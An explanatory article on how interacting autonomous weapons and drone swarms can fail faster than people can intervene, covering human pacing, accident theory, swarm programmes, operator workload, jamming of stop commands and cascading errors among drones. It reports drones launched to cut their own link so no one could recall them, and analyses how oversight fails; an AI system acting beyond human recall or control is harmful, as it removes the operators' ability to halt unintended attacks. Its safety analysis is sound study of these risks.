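# How interacting autonomous weapons can fail when no human sets the pace

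## Autonomous weapons, human pacing and emergent failure

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies and armies have used narrow forms of such weapons for decades, chiefly to shoot down missiles and rockets that arrive faster than a crew can respond. Militaries are now fielding them for more tasks and in larger numbers, so the weapons are more likely to meet, whether inside one formation, alongside allied systems or across a front line. Safety then depends both on whether each weapon works properly and on how the weapons behave together when they react to one another faster than people can follow.

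Suppose two states patrol either side of a disputed sea boundary with armed uncrewed boats. The northern boats approach any unknown vessel within three kilometres and track it with a targeting radar. The software on the southern boats treats a targeting radar on an approaching vessel as the start of an attack and permits fire in self-defence. One night a current carries a southern boat towards the boundary. A northern boat approaches and tracks it, the southern boat fires, and the rest of the northern patrol returns fire and sinks two vessels. All this takes less than a minute. Neither government wanted it, and engineers who check the logs find no malfunction on either side.

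Crews aboard would have slowed events between the radar contact and the first shot. An officer who notices a targeting radar will usually try the radio, turn away or ask headquarters, which gives the other captain time to see the turn and switch the radar off. Human pacing is this delay, which occurs when a person must understand and approve each step before the next.

### Terms

The most widely cited definitions come from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy directive on these weapons. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator, even if one is watching and could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks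 of one model.

The line is less clear in the field than on paper. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes drones sent against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose. How operators use a weapon matters as much as how it is built. The maker of the Altius drone markets it as able to run a whole mission under supervision, but operators have reportedly kept the final decision on each target.

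A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate so that one operator directs the group rather than each vehicle. An engagement is one attack by a weapon on one target, and an unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense's definition of an unintended engagement also covers civilian harm beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

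An emergent failure arises from how systems interact, even though each system works as designed. It fits awkwardly into the directive's definition of failure, which is a loss of intended function in "the system", in the singular. The directive lists causes such as coding errors, jamming, human mistakes and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The two patrols would have to go under the last of these, although nothing in either patrol had lost its function.

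Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, classifies autonomous weapons by what the operator can still do. With an operator in the loop, the weapon stops after each task and waits for approval. With an operator on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while the operator watches and can halt it. With an operator out of the loop, nobody can observe the weapon and correct it in time.

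The same targeting error can do different amounts of harm depending on how the loop is arranged. Scharre compares four radar-hunting weapons, two real and two hypothetical, and supposes that each mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew already has in mind, so the crew would see one bad result and stop firing. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each Harpy can destroy only one wrong target, but the operator may be unable to recall those already in the air. A reusable drone that needed permission for each shot would do about as much harm as the HARM. The same drone without that requirement could keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

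An operator on the loop falls somewhere between these, depending on speed. Scharre compares the situation to a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, where a steering wheel in front of an inattentive passenger gives only an illusion of control.

Human pacing may have prevented a catastrophe in at least one case. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a first strike with five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre, who retells the episode, concedes that nobody can know what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

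Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee safety, however. Operators may approve what the screen shows them without questioning it, as the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery did in 2003 before shooting down a British aircraft. People also contribute less when they have less time. Scharre notes that in chess games with 30 to 60 seconds per move, a human partner added nothing to a computer's play and sometimes made it worse.

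### Three cases to keep apart

The phrase "interacting autonomous weapons" covers three situations with different causes and, to a large extent, different remedies.

Within one swarm, a vehicle's false detection may spread to the others over their data link. The vehicles may also make a shared error, where all of them make the same mistake at once because they use the same software, data or sensors. In a harmless example, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific crossed the international date line and every aircraft's computers shut down. Scharre contrasts this with human errors, which tend to vary from person to person, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. Failures within one swarm are the easiest of the three situations to study in advance, since one military owns all the vehicles and can fly them together on a test range.

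Friendly systems can also attack each other. The weapons may come from different manufacturers, services or countries, and they depend on recognition systems such as IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query and reply. There may be no single engineering team that has seen all the software involved. However, a common command can still order joint trials, impose rules on everyone and switch the weapons off.

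Finally, opposing systems can provoke each other, as the two patrols did. Nobody can inspect both sets of instructions, because rivals do not share their algorithms. Scharre adds that they have good reason not to, since an opponent who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. There is also no one above the two sides with the power to stop them. A better IFF code would not have helped the two patrols, because neither boat took the other for a friend. The problem was what each side's software inferred from the other's conduct.

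One situation can lead to another. A shared error that sends a whole swarm across a boundary may trigger a response from an opponent's weapons.

### Why some accidents are hard to foresee

Much of this concern draws on a theory that predates the weapons, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed in his book *Normal Accidents*. The theory's standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory uses two ideas. Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one event sets off the next quickly, with little slack for anyone to step in.

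Both were present at Three Mile Island. In Scharre's account, drawn from Perrow, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered its indicator light. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to let off steam, then stuck open while its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck-open one after two hours and twenty minutes.

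Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable without the other. A large university is complex, and its parts affect each other in surprising ways, but the surprises unfold over weeks, so people have time to improvise. A dam is tightly coupled, because water rushes out as soon as the wall gives way, but engineers know the main ways a dam fails and can build against them. When a system has both properties, designers have not foreseen the particular combination of events, so they have not guarded against it, and operators have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they come with the design, even if they are rare.

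Autonomous weapons that meet each other are plausibly both complex and tightly coupled. If two opposing patrols had 20 boats each, they would form 400 pairs of opponents that could react to each other, even before accounting for weather, decoys or the order of events. The faster their software reacts, the tighter the coupling. On this view, a human in the loop matters because waiting for approval separates each engagement from the next. Scharre likens the operator to a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold.

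A weapon that rarely fails can still cause many accidents, because the expected number of accidents is the chance of one per encounter multiplied by the number of encounters. Scharre gives the example of a weapon that wrongly attacks friendly forces once in 10,000 encounters, and points out that a large campaign can produce millions of encounters. At that rate, one million encounters would mean 100 attacks on friendly forces. Shared software adds a danger that the expected number does not show, because the accidents may come all together after a long quiet period has convinced everyone that the weapon is safe.

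A weakness of normal accident theory is that it predicts an eventual accident but gives no rate, so a long safe record never quite counts against it. The theory is more useful for identifying where trouble might arise than for estimating how much to expect.

### The case that good organisations can cope

A rival school of researchers started with organisations that, by Perrow's reasoning, should fail often but do not. Their standard case is the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, accepted that earlier research expected most organisations of this type to "fail spectacularly at some point". Flight operations at sea had the most extreme conditions and the least stable environment of any activity their group had studied, yet the crews performed well enough that the researchers saw a strong challenge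 to existing theory.

Their explanation starts from the fact that nobody, on or off the ship, can know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. The crew divides the work among small groups that coordinate constantly, through formal and informal rules that sailors follow almost without noticing. Organisations that manage this are called high-reliability organisations, and the claim that they can run hazardous systems safely for decades is high-reliability theory.

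Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963 it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction. In 2003 an admiral told Congress that no submarine certified under the programme had been lost. Scharre respects this record but doubts that militaries could repeat it with autonomous weapons. Other parts of the American military do not work this way, Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and many services in many countries would have autonomous weapons.

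There are other reasons for caution. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, points out that the original studies covered parts of larger organisations. Flight operations, for example, are only one of the things a carrier does. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) list the main works on both sides and were dissatisfied with how the two schools had argued with each other. The carrier's safety also depends partly on human pacing. Any sailor on the deck who sees a danger can stop flight operations, but a fast exchange between machines leaves no time for that kind of intervention.

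The theory is most persuasive for accidents within one swarm or between friendly systems, where one organisation can rehearse daily, record near misses and change its rules. It is much less useful when an enemy controls half of the system, because it relies on the kind of cooperation found on a flight deck, where the crews all want the aircraft to land and can talk to each other about how to do it.

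### Where the concern came from

The Pentagon was already worried about unintended engagements in 2012, when it issued the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons. Two years later, a conference paper by John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research applied the study of catastrophic accidents to these weapons. The main early statement is Scharre's February 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre set aside law and ethics by assuming a weapon that could operate lawfully under most conditions, then compared its risks with those of a similar weapon that kept a human in the loop. He concluded that they differed in the possible scale of a failure, which could extend to "mass fratricide", his term for large numbers of weapons turning on their own side. He also cited the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms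 helped drive American share prices down within minutes, to argue that competing automated systems could trigger harmful reactions in each other.

At that time Scharre could write that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", apart from defensive systems. Just Security now cites the V2U, a Russian attack drone in use since February 2025 that can reportedly find, choose and strike targets without an operator. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive and required annual reviews after that. The same month, Senator Gallego's office published questions to the defence secretary, including how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems.

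Research on how autonomous weapons interact has lagged behind this problem. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) warn that testing cannot fully anticipate emergent behaviour, but they focus mostly on what a single system might do in unfamiliar conditions, and much less on what two systems that each work properly might do to each other.

There is no known case of a flash war, in which automated systems exchange attacks that escalate before people can intervene. This is only mildly reassuring, since until recently few opposing weapons could have started one. The evidence is therefore indirect. Automated air defences have shot down friendly aircraft, but in small numbers and with crews present who could stop the firing. Trading algorithms have driven each other into sudden crashes, but in markets where a regulator can suspend trading. Simulated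 crises can put automated forces on both sides, but the participants have nothing real to lose.

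## Drone swarms in service and development, and what their operators can still stop

Whether a person could interrupt a clash between autonomous weapons depends on how many weapons one operator directs, which decisions the software makes, and whether the operator still has a radio link to them. Most drones that armies buy and fly in bulk in late 2026 do not coordinate with each other, so they are not swarms in the strict sense, and a pilot usually still picks the target. The best-known exceptions come from the war in Ukraine, where evidence is patchy and both sides have reasons to exaggerate.

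### The United States: large purchases and unfinished software

American research on coordinated drones goes back a decade. In October 2016, three Navy fighters released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones over a test range in California, and the drones formed up and moved between tasks as a group. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) later ran field exercises with swarms of air and ground vehicles at Army urban training sites, under a research program called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics).

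In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised to field thousands of affordable drones within two years under a programme named Replicator, intended mainly to counter China. *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reports that senior officials were satisfied in January 2025 that the programme was on schedule, but many people who worked on it from outside the Pentagon thought it needed far more money and weapons.

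Drone Dominance, a Pentagon program that began in 2025, buys cheap one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on the target. It aims to buy more than 200,000 by 2027. Military operators test competing models in contests called Gauntlets. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that they flew 23 models on 1,858 sorties in the second contest. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones based on the first contest and now plans to buy about 60,000 from the leading firms. Range has improved quickly. All 11 models in the long-distance trial reached 15 kilometres, while only 24% of drones in the first contest reached 10. None of these figures measures coordination, so for now the program is adding more weapons but not necessarily creating swarms.

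The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is coordination software meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. The Pentagon opened a competition for it in January 2026. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the department's progress announcement of 19 November, in which a senior official said that the programme "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". This is an aim, and the announcement did not include the number of vehicles per operator or the time a recall order would take to reach the whole fleet. The department will publish results only when the competition ends.

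Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026 to bring these efforts together. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes its purpose as the rapid adoption of uncrewed systems across all the armed forces. The command does not exist yet, but a team named Project Agincourt is preparing it for 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November sets earlier deadlines, including a nominee for commander by 7 January. The approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), concerns "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". A single command could impose one recall procedure on drones from dozens of makers, which would help when friendly systems meet, but the mission statement does not commit it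 to do so.

### Ukraine and the test near Bakhmut

Ukraine officially says it fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Consistent with this, soldiers in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* describe drones that find, follow and destroy a target, but only after a person decides on the attack. The defence ministry and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology cluster, have also run a large trial of automatic terminal guidance against moving targets, according to Ракурс's *Минобороны испытало дроны с ИИ-донаведением*. Terminal guidance usually takes over for the last stretch of flight after a pilot has chosen the target, so the drone can still hit it when jamming cuts off the pilot's video feed.

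Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) summarises the policy as a ban on AI in the final stage of interception. Read literally, that would rule out the guidance modules in the ministry's own trial. The ban and the trial are compatible only if the ban covers choosing a target but not steering towards it.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has described a test that went much further. Around the middle of 2024, he said, ten drones flew towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in what he called "Terminator mode". They cut their communications link, searched an area with onboard software and attacked what they found. *New Scientist* published his account on 10 June 2026, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats the magazine's headline.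 Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, puts the dead at two soldiers or more.

Nobody could have stopped the drones after launch. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that they then had no video feed and "no connection" of any kind. People chose only the area, the time and whether to launch.

Kokhanovskyy, a developer who sells this kind of technology, says the test took place, but Kyiv has not confirmed it and his company has not repeated the claim. Without video from the ten drones, somebody else must have watched the area to know whom they killed, yet the public accounts rely on Kokhanovskyy alone, which weakens his claim. Whether the test was the first of its kind is also open to dispute. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, used in Libya the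 year before, as able to attack without a data link to an operator, although it did not establish that they had killed anyone in that mode.

It is also unclear whether the ten drones were a swarm. Small Wars Journal calls them one, but it describes only ten machines hunting in the same area, without explaining how they divided targets or signaled each other to keep away. They may have been ten separate autonomous weapons. If so, the test was less technically advanced, but the drones would have been no easier to stop.

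Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, keeps a person in the process, at least for now. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that humans are necessary only at the last step.

### Russia and China

The physical evidence is better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A small winged drone was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, when it hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting, says that Ukrainian investigators examined debris from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) says that they found unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreck, along with a Jetson Orin, a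 small computer that the American firm Nvidia sells commercially.

The investigators serve one side in the war, but other experts can inspect a circuit board and readable code, unlike a developer's recollection. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Katola's headline. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, people had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, so they had chosen the type of target and left the software to find one. The three civilians died because the drone failed to clear a building on the way. A pilot watching a video feed might have seen the wall, but this drone had no link to a pilot. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia concerns one aircraft and does not involve coordination with others.

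Chinese demonstrations have involved many more drones. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 one of its institutes released a video of a truck that launches drones from 48 tubes. Neither demonstration showed how armed versions would choose targets or who could recall them.

The number of drones flown together is weak evidence of autonomy in any country, since light shows fly thousands of drones along paths that a computer planned beforehand. A better demonstration, which advertising rarely includes, would be to remove several drones in mid-flight, or cut the link to the operator, and see whether the others took over the missing drones' tasks.

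| Programme or event | Vehicles that coordinate | What the software decides | Who can halt it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, United States (research) | More than 100 | Movements within a plan that the commander picks | Swarm commander | Field exercises with workload measurements |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, United States | Not published | Division of tasks in a mixed fleet | One operator, by intention | Official announcement, in Newsroom America |
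| Drone Dominance, United States | No results published | Varies by model | Operator, while the link holds | Flight contests, in Harper |
| Test near Bakhmut, Ukraine, 2024 | Ten launched, coordination unclear | Search, choice of target and attack | Nobody after launch | One developer's account, in Small Wars Journal |
| Interceptor battery, Ukraine | 64 planned | Everything before the last step | A person at the last step | The developer's plan |
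| Zaporizhzhia attack, Russia, 2026 | One drone | Final target within a chosen type | Nobody after launch | Wreckage, in Katola |
| Fixed-wing launches, China | 119 in 2017 | Formation flight; choice of targets unknown | Not published | Demonstrations by the maker |

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers on human–robot teams use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can manage to an acceptable standard. A simple estimate needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it before it can work alone again. Then

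fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

Suppose a patrol drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of an operator's attention. In those 60 seconds the operator can attend to six other drones, so one person can manage seven in all. In a fight, drones need attention sooner and for longer. If each drone can fly unattended for only 20 seconds, and each decision takes 20 seconds because the situation is confusing, the estimate falls to two.

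Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the vehicles need attention one at a time. If all seven raise an alarm together, the last one waits a full minute. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, warn against naming a universal limit, because the limit varies widely with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

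If all 64 interceptors in the planned battery find targets at once, and one person approves the interceptions one by one at five seconds each, the last approval comes after 320 seconds. By then the incoming aircraft will probably have passed. The battery therefore needs either more operators or a single approval that covers many interceptions. With a single approval, a person still authorizes the interceptions but no longer examines each target.

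OFFSET also got past the limit by having people direct groups. A commander chose a "play", a prepared manoeuvre such as surrounding a building, and could adjust it slightly. Oregon State University quotes Julie Adams, who led the workload research, as saying that one person cannot drive that many vehicles individually. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another OFFSET interface. Its user drew a pattern on a touchscreen to show where the swarm should be dense or sparse. Every rover received the same pattern and worked out its own movements, so the pattern takes no longer to draw for 100 rovers than for 10.

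A commander with a fan-out of seven can handle 140 drones if they are organized into seven groups of 20, because the commander pays attention to groups rather than individual drones. One command can halt a whole group. Noticing that one drone in the group is about to attack an ambulance is much harder, because a display built for groups may not show it.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured how demanding this kind of command is. During the field exercises, swarm commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore physiological sensors. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commanders' estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but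 only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions, often in difficult heat and wind.

That is good evidence that a trained person can run a large swarm through a mission, but weaker evidence that they can stop one. A commander who is overloaded for three minutes in an hour can still succeed, because the vehicles carry on with the play. But the clash between the two imagined sea patrols took less than a minute, so it could begin and end while the commander was overloaded. Overload is also most likely when a lot is happening at once.

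The phrase "one person" also leaves out the rest of the human team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by a team in the same programme, lists five human roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a "swarm health engineer", a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander did not command the swarm directly, so the commander's order to halt had to pass through another person before it reached a machine.

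The number of drones on a screen can also change abruptly, as vehicles crash or reinforcements arrive. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Accuracy hardly changed when the number of drones changed by two between clips, but it fell when the number rose by eight. After small reductions, people still felt the strain of the larger group. The samples were small, and the task covered only monitoring, which software can partly take over. Even so, it seems unwise to rely on an operator to notice a problem with one drone just after many others arrive.

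### The supervisor's time budget

An operator monitoring autonomous weapons must complete five steps to halt them. The times below are assumptions for a fairly favourable case, in which the operator is alert and the link works.

1. **Noticing** that something on the display is wrong: 3 seconds.
2. **Comprehending** what it is, for example that the "enemy" vehicle is one's own: 7 seconds.
3. **Deciding** to stop the attack: 3 seconds.
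4. **Transmitting** the command: 1 second.
5. **Taking effect**, as the drones receive the order and turn away: 2 seconds.

The total is 16 seconds. In that time, software that takes two seconds to go from detecting an object to starting an attack can do so eight times.

The damage depends on how often the whole swarm attacks. If 20 drones, all able to fire several times, each begin one attack every 30 seconds, the swarm starts about two attacks every three seconds. At that rate, it starts roughly 11 attacks in the 16 seconds between the first visible sign of trouble and the stop command taking effect. If every attack needs prior approval, it starts at most one in that time.

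Operators also cannot stop a drone that is already too close to its target. A drone diving at 30 metres per second covers 480 metres in 16 seconds, so the command comes too late for any drone that was within that distance of its target when the trouble began.

Seven seconds for comprehension is not especially pessimistic. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries either 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In five untimed practice rounds with two possible answers, the average participant got only 2.65 right, barely better than guessing. These were untrained members of the public, and a professional would do better, but they also had only one aircraft to look at.

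Stopping the drones too late to save the first targets may still save the rest, particularly when the drones spend minutes flying to the area or searching it. A late stop offers little protection in a fast exchange, where the opponent's weapons have already responded to the first shots by the time the operator understands what is happening.

### Advice from the machine

Software can also speed up the human steps. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to help staff identify targets. A team of twenty using it performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand support staff. But the supervisor then judges the machine's behaviour using information that a machine has selected, so effective supervision depends heavily on whether people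 notice when that information is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, participants identified an aircraft and then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random and described its source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

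People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated 25% chance, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Confidence in their own skill also mattered. People who had failed every practice round followed the AI over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Switching is not always a mistake, since the advice was often right.

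Kahn and colleagues ran the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for other differences. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. These results are encouraging for training, but the cadets were volunteers from one course and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

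The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion by far the bigger problem. That figure is somewhat doubtful, because the cadets' 516 rounds are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44% of them). The count therefore seems to include many rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change the answer.

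The experiments tested errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. This is the larger gap for swarm supervision, because an operator on the loop mainly faces errors of omission. If the swarm misidentifies a target, the display shows an ordinary attack in progress, and the operator has to object without any prompt.

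### What jamming does to a stop command

A stop command is a radio message, so a jammer can block it by flooding the drone's receiver with noise on the same frequencies, even when the operator's transmitter is working. The fourth step in the time budget then lasts as long as the jamming does. The operator may not know that the command didn't arrive, because jamming can also block the drones' confirmations.

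Under partial jamming, a stop command may reach only some of the drones in a swarm. Suppose each of ten drones has a 70% chance of receiving the command, independently of the others. The chance that all ten receive it is 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%, and on average three drones carry on. Sending the command three times raises the chance that all ten have stopped to about 76%, but each repetition takes time. Real jamming tends to hit neighbouring drones together, so the failures would cluster.

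Designers must therefore decide beforehand what a drone should do if it loses contact with its operator. If it keeps attacking, it stays useful under heavy jamming, but nobody can recall it. The drones near Bakhmut, which reportedly cut their own link, were an extreme version of this choice. Alternatively, the drone can be designed to attack only while it keeps receiving a fresh authorization signal, and otherwise to fly home or land. A jammed drone then stops attacking, which is safer but gives the enemy an easy way to disable it. A military that expects to fight under jamming will be strongly tempted to choose the first design.

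Jamming does not always force that choice. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot can still see the drone's video and break off the attack. But the cable limits range, and it suits single drones better than a dense group, whose cables could tangle.

When operators can't contact a drone after launch, they have to control it through choices made beforehand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes this point about legal responsibility, arguing that once a drone is beyond contact, only the instructions it carried at take-off count. The same is true for safety. Operators can choose the area and the type of target, or load limits that work without a radio, such as a cap on the number of attacks, but they must do so before anyone knows which other weapons, friendly or hostile, the drones will meet.

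## How an error spreads inside one swarm

When nobody can reach a swarm by radio, the only checks during the flight are those the drones make on each other. These checks depend on the same data links that carry errors between drones, and often on the same software that produces the errors. A swarm can be far more reliable than a single drone, or it can turn one drone's mistake into an attack by all of them, depending on how it combines information from its drones.

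### How a swarm coordinates

Local motion rules keep vehicles together without a leader. *Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) starts from a common version in which each robot tries to keep a fixed distance from every neighbour it detects, moving away from those that are too close and towards those that are too far away. No robot has a map of the whole group, yet simulated groups of 25 to 60 robots end up travelling in roughly the same direction.

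Drones in a swarm can agree on a number, such as the position of a target, by averaging. Each drone repeatedly shifts its estimate towards those of the drones it is linked to. If three drones place a lorry at 100, 110 and 150 metres along a road, they settle on the average, 120 metres. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) shows that this works even when each drone is linked to only a few others, provided that the links run both ways and connect the whole group, directly or through intermediaries.

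Drones in a swarm can divide up work by auction. One drone announces a task, the others send bids that reflect, for example, their distance from it, and the best bid wins. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a design for a search-and-rescue drone swarm with no central auctioneer. Each group of drones keeps its own copy of the task list, and the copies synchronise when messages get through. An armed swarm could assign targets in the same way.

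### Shared error

Suppose ten drones look at a parked lorry. Each has a 5% chance of classifying it as a missile launcher, and the swarm attacks if at least six agree. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly *k* drones are wrong is

C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10−*k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drones out of ten. Adding this up for six to ten drones gives about 3 in a million. If the errors are identical, the drones are all right or all wrong together, and the swarm attacks the lorry 5% of the time. The vote then achieves nothing. One drone would be wrong just as often, but now ten drones act on the mistake.

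Real swarms fall somewhere between, because their errors have different causes. Glare or a tree in the way may mislead one drone and not another, since each drone looks from a different place. But Colijn and Podar point out that a classifier also loses accuracy when the world stops matching its training data, for example because an army changes its uniforms. That problem affects every drone in the swarm that was trained on the old pictures.

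Even a small proportion of shared errors can greatly increase how often the swarm attacks the wrong target. Suppose 1% of lorries have an unusual crane that fools all ten drones, and the drones err independently about 4% of the time on the rest. Each drone is still wrong 5% of the time, but the swarm now attacks about 1% of lorries, more than 3,000 times the rate for independent errors. Adding drones cannot bring that below 1%. An enemy also has a reason to look for features that fool every drone, since one good decoy could then draw the whole swarm.

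Some of the clearest measurements of how much agents' errors overlap come from language models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model on the same forecasting questions. A group of *N* agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ is equivalent to about *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent agents, so ten of these agents were equivalent to about 1.4. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone.

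Using different models may help less than hoped. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Drones with cameras probably make the same mistakes less often, because their views differ, whereas the language models all read the same text. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how to train several accurate models from one dataset so that they seldom fail on the same input, as a voting swarm would need.

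### A cascade from one false report

A swarm can also go wrong when nearly all its sensors are right, if the drones report one after another and each combines the earlier verdicts with its own reading. The earlier verdicts can come to outweigh anything a later drone could observe, so its own reading no longer affects what it does. Economists call this an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out a simple model in which each member sees earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Applied to the lorry, the model can run as follows.

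1. The first drone misreads the lorry and reports a launcher.
2. The second drone reads it correctly. The report and the reading are equally good evidence and cancel out, so the software picks at random and happens to report a launcher.
3. The third drone also reads it correctly, but it has two reports pointing the other way. It has no way to tell that the second was a coin toss, so it reports a launcher too.
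4. Every later drone is in the same position as the third and does the same.

All ten drones report a launcher, although nine of the ten sensors were right. If each sensor is right with probability *p*, the chance that the group ends up in a correct cascade is

*p*(*p* + 1) ÷ 2(1 − *p* + *p*²).

For *p* = 0.95, this probability is 97.2%, which leaves a 2.8% chance of a wrong cascade. That is lower than a single drone's 5% chance of error, but about 10,000 times higher than the error rate of the independent vote with the same sensors.

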